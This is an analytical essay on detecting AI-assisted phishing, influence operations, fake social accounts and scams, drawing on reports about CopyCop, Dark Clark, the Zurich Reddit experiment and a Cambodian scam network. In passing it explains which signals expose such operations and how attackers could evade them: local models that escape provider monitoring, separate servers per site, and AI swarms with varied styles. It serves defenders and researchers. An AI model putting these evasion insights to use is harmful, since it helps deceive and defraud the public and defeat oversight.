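Suppose that someone sends a million phishing emails and the click rate among those that arrive is 10.4%, as in Braunschweig. If the filter blocked 99.9% of the emails, the rate Google advertises for all threats together, 1,000 would arrive and about 104 people would click. If it did as badly as the university's filter, nearly all the emails would arrive and about 104,000 people would click. That is a thousand times as many clicks, while personalization probably about doubled the click rate. Neither catch rate is likely to be right for personalized phishing in general, and there seems to be no good published estimate of the true rate.

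Czybik and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting phishing from its language alone, but they think detection becomes feasible once a campaign shows repeated patterns. In their trial, sender names would have been a reliable signal because thousands of emails came from a small set of invented people. Attackers can adapt, but replacing names, domains and servers still takes money and effort, even when a model writes emails for three cents.

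Someone also has to receive enough of the emails to notice the pattern. On June 1, 2026, Microsoft observed a scammer sending messages to more than 67,000 users at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours. A script had filled in the names of the impersonated executives, and the messages contained no malicious link or attachment. Each organization received fewer than two on average, so one that looked only at its own mail would have had almost nothing to compare. Microsoft could see that the messages belonged together. A giant email provider should therefore do better against this kind of campaign than a single university can, though some people may still reply before the pattern is clear.

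### How much malicious email do models already write?

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of real emails that Barracuda had detected as spam or attacks. They estimate that by April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in this collection.

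Nobody can tell for certain from looking at an email whether a model wrote it, so Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* relies on the emails' dates. The collection starts in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, when people almost certainly still wrote their own spam. The share of these old emails that an AI-writing detector flags is therefore its false positive rate.

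If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the old emails and then flags 51% of the new ones, such errors can account for only about one percentage point of the 51. Because detectors can also miss machine-written text, the researchers tested theirs on emails they had generated themselves. All three of their detection methods showed a steady rise in flagged emails after ChatGPT came out, and they based their estimates on the most precise one. The approach assumes that human scammers haven't started writing more like chatbots since 2022.

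The headline of Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, omits that the 51% figure covers only spam that Barracuda caught. A sample of caught messages can't be used to calculate a catch rate or estimate how common machine-written email is.

Suppose models wrote half of 1,000 business email compromise messages. If a filter catches 60% of the human-written messages and 10% of the machine-written ones, it catches 300 human-written messages and 50 machine-written ones. Models would then have written 14% of the caught messages, the same share Hao and colleagues found. But the share would also be 14% if models had written only 14% of all the messages and the filter caught both kinds equally well, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the filter is worse at catching machine-written messages.

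Barracuda caught many of the machine-written emails in the study, so using a model doesn't make an email undetectable. These emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the others, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to the way marketers test different wordings. Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing and haven't changed their strategy. Cidon, who worked on the study, thinks there are still effective ways to counter these emails as long as they remain text-based.

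This was the situation in April 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Hao and colleagues also measured whether a machine wrote the text, not whether anyone had researched the recipient. A machine-written email can still be ordinary bulk spam, which is probably the easiest kind for a filter to handle.

### What the model's provider could have added

A model provider's monitoring adds fairly little against bulk spam, because an email provider that receives 10,000 copies of a message can detect them on its own.

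The move to local models probably weakens defenses against spear phishing more than defenses against spam. If the Braunschweig researchers had been criminals using a hosted model through one account, its provider could have seen thousands of requests about named employees of the same university, each producing an email with a link. That would have been strong evidence of phishing before any email was sent. The recipients' email providers would have had to identify the same campaign from messages that all looked different. Because the models ran locally, no model provider could see the requests. Spear phishing is also where the filters' performance is least certain.

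Running a model locally helps an attacker stay hidden, but in a small trial with consenting participants, the local models the researchers used produced worse profiles than ChatGPT did. That gap should narrow as open-weight models improve.

Defenders can also target the services that scammers share, whichever model writes the emails. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a phishing-as-a-service platform. Microsoft had detected an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month linked to the platform in the second half of 2025, but only 1.2 million in June 2026. No single service had replaced it at a similar scale. However, Microsoft detected about 2.4 billion phishing emails in total that June, so even at its earlier level Tycoon2FA would have accounted for less than 1% of them. Some scammers are expanding beyond email. By the end of June, malicious calls over Microsoft Teams had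 reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

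## Two Russian influence operations, one on its own models and one on ChatGPT

An influence operation is a covert, organized attempt to sway public opinion under false identities. Unlike a phishing email, which works only if the victim does something, it may only need people to read what it publishes. It therefore often involves no malicious link for a scanner to find or payment for a bank to hold. But it still relies on companies that host websites, platforms that carry posts and editors who publish articles, and any of them might notice it.

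The Russian operation CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, wrote articles with models on its own servers, where no AI provider could monitor their use. The people behind Dark Clark, another Russian operation, used ChatGPT, mostly for office work.

### How investigators linked CopyCop's websites

The CopyCop network creates websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, attributes over 300 sites created in 2025 to the network. The company's analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

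The sites usually publish ordinary news rewritten by a language model, which makes them look like working newspapers. Occasionally the operators use a site to publish a fabricated story, which pro-Russian influencers then spread. In April 2025, for example, a site named Capital City Daily published a video in which a supposed Mexican cartel member claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to cartels.

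The sites were fairly easy to link because CopyCop builds them in bulk. It registered 35 American-themed sites on January 29, 2025. Most used Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real server, but the analysts concluded that all 35 were almost certainly at one internet address. The same address hosted part of Truefact, a fictional fact-checking organization. Truefact's German site was at a second address, in Russia, which also hosted several of Dougan's personal projects and an older CopyCop site. The analysts found new sites through each shared server.

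A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because a hosting company may put many unrelated customers on one server, but it becomes much stronger when other details match. For instance, two of Truefact's French pages started as copies of sites that CopyCop had used during France's 2024 elections.

The analysts also had registration records for the French sites. CopyCop registered at least 141 of these sites in clusters between February and June 2025, using at least 43 throwaway email accounts. Once the analysts knew the servers, they could also find older sites on them, including one from August 2024 that posed as a French royalist party. They found no mention of that site anywhere else and couldn't work out its purpose.

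Some articles still contained remarks from the model that wrote them. One from February 2025 included the model's description of its own instructions and a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Another, an "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. These remarks show that a model wrote the text and nobody proofread it, but they don't identify the operator, because any careless website owner could make the same mistake.

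The analysts also watched who spread the stories. In June 2025 a site impersonating Armenia's Green Party accused a French company of conspiring to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports", but linked to an article that another CopyCop site had published two days earlier. Social media accounts with a history of promoting CopyCop then shared the story.

None of this evidence came from a model provider. Other investigators, including Microsoft, Clemson University and the French government agency VIGINUM, broadly agree with Recorded Future about the network. The websites could be identified by their servers, registrations and promoters, which would have looked much the same if people had written every article.

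But the total of 300 sites makes the network sound bigger than it was. Recorded Future's list for France has about 140 addresses, and more than a quarter of them are mirrors, or copies of others on the list. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media, and the other 29 were just republishing news.

### Did CopyCop really run its own models?

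Several sources provide evidence that Dougan's operation runs its own models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU paid for his model servers. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan complained that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news. He also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama and described asking the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. In March, a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models, appeared on a domain linked to Dougan. In June, he told French media that the operation didn't rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.

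Dougan is not a very reliable witness. In March 2025 CopyCop's operators registered a parody of NewsGuard, which had investigated him. Recorded Future thinks they did it to troll researchers. But the login page and the Treasury's findings don't depend on Dougan's word, so the conclusion that CopyCop hosted its own models seems well supported.

The evidence about which model it used is much weaker. The analysts looked for a Llama model with a cutoff close to the leftover January 2023 date, then picked its two most popular uncensored versions, both with about 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that models can give the wrong cutoff date. Which version it used matters little for monitoring, since Meta couldn't have watched either one.

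The analysts think using local models probably handicapped CopyCop. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's models seem to have had trouble following them. The operators wanted each rewritten article in JSON, a format that other software can read, presumably so a script could post it automatically. Sometimes the model replied with a request for clarification, and the script published the request.

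This looks like a handicap, but it may have come more from using a small model and never checking the output than from running the model locally. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. An operator who switched to a current one would probably leave fewer of these mistakes. Investigators would lose a helpful clue, but they would still have the shared servers and registration emails.

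### What exposing CopyCop achieved

Exposure didn't stop the network from growing. Recorded Future first described CopyCop in May and June 2024, and several other organizations published their own investigations. In 2025 the network added the 300 sites, began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and targeted new countries, including Canada, Moldova and Armenia. Its methods changed little. One change was the mirrors, which the analysts think it added partly to survive takedowns.

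Nobody knows how large CopyCop would have become without the publicity. But its operators kept reusing servers, and they would have had a strong reason to stop if exposure had hurt the operation badly. Losing a website is a minor setback for someone who can register 35 in a day. Recorded Future gives no figure for how many sites hosting companies took down.

Platforms' actions can also be easy to get around. Some platforms limit the visibility of links to the website of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization closely connected to CopyCop. So a contributor republished one of the foundation's articles, an attack on Moldova's president, on a different website. Influencers then shared versions from a third site, the "London Times".

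Investigators often use the Breakout Scale to describe how far such stories spread. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the six-category scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about ChatGPT user data |
| 2 | Several platforms without breaking out, or several communities on one platform | The Iranian comments described below |
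| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Many CopyCop stories |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media | Some CopyCop stories |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or politicians | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | None of the operations here |

The Category 1 example comes from June 2026, when OpenAI found China-linked accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. Most of their posts got little or no engagement.

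Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4 and had previously reached Category 5. Another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably published more, so the amount of text CopyCop produced can't alone explain its success. The stories that spread relied on faked videos, forged documents and friendly influencers, while the language model mostly wrote the ordinary articles around them. Cutting off the model would have made the newspapers less convincing, but CopyCop would still have had the videos, documents and influencers.

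The ordinary articles may have another purpose that the Breakout Scale can't measure. Dougan has spoken openly about trying to get Russian claims into AI models, through the search results the models retrieve or the data developers train them on. An article could help with this even if no human reads it. The checkpoints here would be search engines and AI developers, which can decide not to index or train on known CopyCop sites. A published list of the network's addresses helps them do this, even if publishing it doesn't slow the network down.

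The figures on CopyCop date from September 2025, when it was already targeting Armenia ahead of the country's 2026 parliamentary elections. Not every Russian operator has switched to local models as CopyCop did. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes a July 2026 investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at Politology, a Russian influence network active in Africa and Latin America. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) mentions a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used Claude to produce articles. Some operators evidently still find hosted models convenient enough to accept the risk of being watched.

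### What OpenAI learned about Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 8, 2026, covers an Iranian operation and Dark Clark, whose operators worked from Russia and targeted Latin America. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so they used VPNs to hide their location.

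The operators of the ChatGPT operation mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports exceptions in which they created fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

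The internal reports described a think tank, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Someone using the false name Mia Clark hired local researchers, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. The center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. OpenAI's evidence indicates that the employees did not know they were working for Russians. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI considers the center the most complex front it has disrupted in two and a half years.

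A social platform probably couldn't have discovered this. Platforms look for fake accounts, but the center's researchers were real people in Latin America sharing their own work. An AI detector wouldn't have helped, because people wrote the articles. The lie was about who the researchers worked for, which they didn't know themselves.

The reports also connected activities that looked unrelated from outside, because OpenAI could see one group taking credit for all of them. A school that received one of the group's fake emails couldn't have known that the sender also ran a think tank. Fact-checkers and officials had publicly denied some of the group's false claims, but nobody had previously attributed these campaigns to Russia, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

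Investigators can also get this kind of information from leaks. In February 2026 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners used leaked documents to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. Investigators can learn as much from a leak as from a model provider's logs, or more, but they can't count on getting one.

Even with the logs, OpenAI couldn't establish who was behind Dark Clark. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to that network, including a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they may have worked for Politology or falsely claimed its activities as their own.

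### How good is the evidence for Category 5?

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, higher than any other operation it has disrupted. The rating depends on a scheme in Peru, which had several steps:

1. According to the operators' reports, in May 2026 they emailed schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
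2. The reports claimed that some schools did so and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place.
3. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.
4. After one Polish story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The last two steps are public, so anyone can check them. The evidence that Russians caused the events is weaker, because much of it comes from operators who exaggerated to their bosses. They could have read about a school event in the news and claimed credit for it. Dated logs could help rule this out if they show that the operators described the scheme before newspapers covered it.

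OpenAI has had to reconsider a rating before. In 2024 it placed another Russian operation, Stop News, in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with UK websites. OpenAI later acknowledged research by VIGINUM and others showing that these partnerships were probably fictional. The Peruvian case has better support, since the articles and the politician's response are real.

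But the scale measures how far a message traveled, so a Category 5 rating doesn't mean that the operation changed many minds. The rating can depend on a single politician, and this one may already have been inclined to agree. DiResta considers it an open question whether campaigns like these influence public opinion at all.

The provider also saw the operation late. OpenAI announced the bans about five months after the emails to the schools, when the events, the press coverage and the politician's response were over and the think tank had published its articles. The bans took away the operators' tool for writing reports, which they could replace with a local model or a word processor. OpenAI also gave information to the relevant authorities, which could matter more than the bans if they act on it.

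### The Iranian articles

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used it to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This case is therefore a better example than Dark Clark of a model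 expanding what an operation could do.

Evidence was also available downstream in this case. One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelancer. But Instagram publicly listed his account's location as Iran, and X showed that his account there connected through a West Asian version of the app, The Straits Times reports. An editor who checked these accounts could have become suspicious without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

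Evidently this wasn't enough, since the articles OpenAI found span about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Editors at small outlets have little time for background checks and may be glad of a free article. Some outlets don't review submissions. Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site where anyone can sign up and the staff don't check posts before they appear. Those posts were still online when NPR reported on the operation. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, removed their author pages.

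OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations over two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. If so, editors are one of the most important checkpoints, but many have fewer resources than a large platform.

### What difference the model made

CopyCop supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least for detection, because investigators found the operation even though no provider could monitor its models. A provider might have noticed the requests for thousands of slanted rewrites earlier, and it could have closed the account. But Dougan already disliked Western models and had a local alternative, so a ban would probably have delayed him only briefly.

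Dark Clark is harder to fit into their argument. If its operators had written their reports on a local model, OpenAI would have seen little or nothing, and the schools, the press and the think tank's readers would have had no more reason to suspect Russia than before. Linvill told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught. The same thing happened to the Date Bait scammers, who had ChatGPT write their daily reports.

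The two cases differ in the same way as bulk and personalized phishing. CopyCop needed hundreds of websites and saved effort by reusing servers and email accounts, which gave investigators a pattern to follow. Dark Clark used one think tank, a fake education official and real employees. This left investigators much less to compare, so losing the model provider's view of the operation would have hurt detection more.

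A provider can sometimes uncover an influence operation from a small part of its activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The investigation began with social media posts that the operators had generated with ChatGPT to advertise the institute, and it led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

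### Operations nobody found

As with scammers, careless operators are the easiest to find. Recorded Future found many of CopyCop's sites by searching near servers it already knew about, a method that would miss a network that used a separate host and email account for every site. OpenAI can find only operations that use its models for something revealing. A team that ran local models, wrote its own reports and kept its websites separate might not appear in either company's publications.

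In principle, the overlap between two lists could give a rough estimate of how many operations exist. If a provider finds A operations, outside researchers find B, and C appear on both lists, the total number is about

AB/C.

Suppose the provider finds 30 operations and the researchers find 40, with 10 in common. The provider has then found a quarter of the researchers' operations. If it has also found a quarter of all operations, there are about 120. The two lists together contain 60, so another 60 remain unknown. (These numbers are invented.)

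The true total is probably higher than 120, because the estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. A team careful enough to avoid ChatGPT is probably also careful about its servers, so careful teams would be missing from both lists more often than the formula assumes. Even this rough calculation would require investigators to agree on what counts as one operation and to share their lists, including unpublished cases.

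## AI accounts among ordinary Reddit users

CopyCop's operators exposed their websites by reusing servers and email accounts. Social platforms look for similar reuse among their users to find networks of fake accounts that one group controls. Most of these methods don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote a post, so using a local model should do little to help a group avoid them. University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum for four months, which became public in April 2025. Their experiment is a rare but badly flawed test of this idea.

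### How platforms find fake accounts

Before an account posts anything, a platform can see the device and internet address that registered it. It can also notice when hundreds of new accounts share a few devices or appear within an hour. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes about 575,000 accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use later. Most were dormant, so their writing can't have helped much in detecting them.

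Once accounts are active, the platform can compare them. Accounts that constantly like each other's posts or promote the same obscure page may have the same owner. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes Deep Entity Classification, a machine learning system that analyzes each account's behavior and connections for patterns such as rapid friend requests and coordinated actions.

Timing is another clue. If two strangers each post once a day at a random minute, the chance that they post in the same minute three days running is about 1 in 3 billion. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 170 innocent pairs would match by luck. Real users would match more often, because thousands of them post at once when, for example, a football team scores. A platform therefore needs several kinds of evidence before it removes anyone.

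Users can report accounts that seem fake. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Meta told Canadian legislators that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in a year and found over 99% of them before any user reported them. The 99% figure leaves out fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

With these methods, it once hardly mattered whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. Fifty employees with fifty fake accounts each need much the same devices, addresses and registrations as a chatbot with 2,500 accounts. If anything, employees were easier to detect because they pasted the same messages everywhere.

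Some of the evidence gets weaker when a model writes something different for each account and answers replies. Copied text disappears, posting times depend more on the conversation, and users have less reason to be suspicious. Registration and device records don't change, because they don't depend on what the accounts write. Links between accounts weaken only partly. An account that mostly talks to strangers has fewer visible links to the rest of its network, but an operation usually wants its accounts to promote something in common.

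Meta's August report describes an Israeli operation, probably working for paying clients, that used AI to write comments tailored to the posts they appeared under. Searching for identical wording would have been a poor way to find the operation's accounts, but they kept appearing in the same places because their purpose was to boost its main accounts. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts.

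### The Zurich experiment

The forum r/changemyview has almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans AI-generated comments.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they used this system to measure persuasion. They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply:

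- A generic reply, for which the models saw only the post.
- A personalized reply, for which they also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- A "community aligned" reply, from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and had a model choose the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. The generic and personalized replies came from a mix of two hosted models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B.

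The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas in all. There were more comments than posts, probably because the accounts also continued some conversations. The draft analyzes only the 478 posts that were not later deleted.

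| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalization made no clear difference, and training the model on the forum's own successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

### How the experiment came to light

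Ho (2025) reported that the researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment, in what they called a "disclosure step". Neither Reddit nor the moderators had exposed it before then. The moderators told the forum on April 26.

Reddit had noticed some of the accounts, however. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts and that Reddit removed 21 of them, but says the order of events is somewhat unclear. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers' post named only 13 accounts. That matches the number left after the removals, so Reddit had probably removed the other 21 before the disclosure.

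Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators said they would have been happy to help with research if asked first, but could not accept researchers actively manipulating members. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

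The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The commission also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate and outside its powers.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects* reports that Reddit banned all the accounts and said it had detected many of them. Reddit also promised to improve its detection. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later said they would not publish the results and had permanently stopped using the data.

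### What it can show about detection

If Reddit did remove 21 accounts during the experiment, it caught 62% of them, but the other 13 were enough to complete the experiment. If those 13 wrote nearly all of the 1,783 comments, each averaged a little over one a day, which is normal for a keen Reddit user. The share of accounts removed is therefore a poor measure of how much an operation gets done.

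We also can't infer from the 62% how well Reddit would detect other operations. One team ran all 34 accounts, so if Reddit recognized something they had in common, this was closer to one test than to 34. Reddit hasn't explained how it identified the accounts it caught. It may simply have distrusted new accounts, in which case it would have caught some honest newcomers too.

The draft makes a stronger claim about human readers, that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This would surprise me more if users had been looking for AI. They did have some reason to look, since the forum bans it, and over a thousand posters got one of these replies.

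The researchers could see only public comments, though. A suspicious user could have reported an account privately, and only the moderators or Reddit would have known.

The experiment was harder to detect than a real influence operation in one respect, because its accounts argued against whatever each poster believed and so had no common message for an investigator to notice. An operation meant to damage Ukraine's reputation has to keep bringing up Ukraine. But the experiment was also less demanding, since a person approved every comment and the accounts didn't have to work together, so it doesn't show that thousands of unsupervised accounts could do the same.

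Because the researchers never asked for consent and then abandoned the data, outsiders can't check when each account disappeared or what it had posted. The persuasion analysis also leaves out 55% of the posts, and the invented life stories make it impossible to tell whether the arguments or the lies changed people's minds. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change.

The experiment doesn't clearly support monitoring by model providers either. Most of the models were hosted, yet the researchers finished the experiment. A single request for a counterargument looks innocent, though a long series of requests to guess strangers' ethnicity and politics looks more suspicious.

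A platform could improve on this test by planting its own AI accounts in communities that had agreed to take part, recording which signals detected them, and counting how many real users the same signals flagged.

### What Meta says about its own detection

Meta has said for years that AI isn't helping fake accounts evade detection. In May 2024, its threat disruption policy director, David Agranovich, said that existing defenses "appear to be effective" because they focus on behavior rather than content, Dawn reported. In December 2025, Meta said it had yet to see AI produce a "step change" in anyone's ability to avoid being detected. It added that harm may be easier to spot downstream when an operation uses several companies' models, because each of those companies sees only part of the operation.

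By August 2026 Meta was more guarded. Every influence network in that month's report used generative AI in some form, which had not been true a year earlier. Meta still considered behavioral detection effective, but described the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite". It expected AI agents that can plan and adapt on their own to be a bigger challenge, though it had not yet seen threat actors use them at scale.

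This is useful evidence that using AI doesn't make a network undetectable. But the report covers only networks that Meta found, so it can't show that detection works as well as before.

Meta also says it catches operations early, but some had time to build an audience. An Iranian network that posed as American activists and students had only 35 accounts, yet about 79,400 accounts followed its Instagram profiles. The Israeli network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers. Some of these followers may have been fake too.

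Meta found at least one network after OpenAI shared information about it. The network's Facebook and Instagram accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli expert community. It had invented analysts with AI-generated photographs and videos, and only about 200 accounts followed its Instagram profiles. Meta might have found such a small network anyway, but if its operators had used only local models, OpenAI would have had no information to share.

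### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 researchers, think the next generation of fake accounts will be much harder to find. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026, describes "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The swarms need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

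Investigators usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as two strangers who always post in the same minute. If every AI agent has its own style, schedule and conversations, there is less similarity to find.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they predict, and much of the paper is prediction. As a reason for doubt, they mention that 1% of users saw 70% of the content in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Swarms might be more effective, but more posts don't guarantee more influence.

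The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) goes further and argues that AI has already eroded many of the old detection advantages. It cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism more than half the time. This makes detection harder for people and software that judge the text, but not for a platform that notices 500 accounts on one device.

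Meta's August report is the better evidence on the present. It shows that networks have started to automate their commenting, but Meta still finds some of them. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 by the contractor Two Six Technologies, similarly finds that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts now behave more like humans. The company could still identify those accounts with machine learning.

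Shared purpose is probably the hardest trait for a swarm to remove. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, and test their detectors on simulated swarms. But real activists also share a purpose and often post in bursts, so a detector strict enough to catch a subtle swarm might silence a genuine protest. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make manipulation harder, not to prevent all of it.

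### Who is still looking

Even good signals need someone to investigate them, and platforms have mixed incentives to do so. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, while users often can't tell that the accounts are fake. They doubt voluntary measures will be enough.

Platforms rarely disclose how many people investigate influence operations, so it is hard to say how staffing has changed since 2024. Meta's list of threat reports shows that it published quarterly until May 2025, then nothing until December, and has followed a half-yearly schedule since. Other defenders may have to wait longer for Meta's findings, though the change doesn't prove that Meta investigates less. Meta still publishes technical indicators from its cases, which researchers can use to look for the same networks elsewhere.

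Outside researchers can also see less than they used to. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow how public posts spread, and its replacement is open to fewer people. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy, partly so that outsiders can check the platforms' claims.

The US government has withdrawn further. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared leads with platforms. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described a broader retreat from efforts to expose influence campaigns, just as leaked documents suggested that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build such campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In 2026 The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* found that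 nothing had yet replaced the federal bodies that used to track these operations.

With fewer leads from government, platforms depend more on each other and on model providers.

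## A Cambodian scam operation found through WhatsApp

In 2026, a lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, helped OpenAI find a network of scammers using ChatGPT. OpenAI banned their accounts, then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places the network in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. These are sites where criminal groups house people, often against their will, to carry out scams.

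In this case, information from WhatsApp led to OpenAI's investigation, whereas Meta found the International Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information. OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have found the Poipet scammers without help.

### From the first message to the payment

The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as the police. It often combined these schemes, for example by having an invented girlfriend recommend a cryptocurrency investment. OpenAI divides conversational scams like these into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting.

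For the ping, or first contact, the scammers used ChatGPT to research dating profiles, create social media posts for their invented characters, and write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram.

The zing is emotional pressure on the target. Depending on the scam, the scammers sent messages promising guaranteed returns, declaring love, asking the target to keep the relationship secret or warning that a bonus was about to expire. They also used ChatGPT to generate images that supported their stories, including passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen.

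In the sting, or extraction of money, the scammers told people to pay an activation fee, a deposit to unlock a reward, or a fine for a crime they hadn't committed, and then to send a screenshot of the transfer. The scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets and some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

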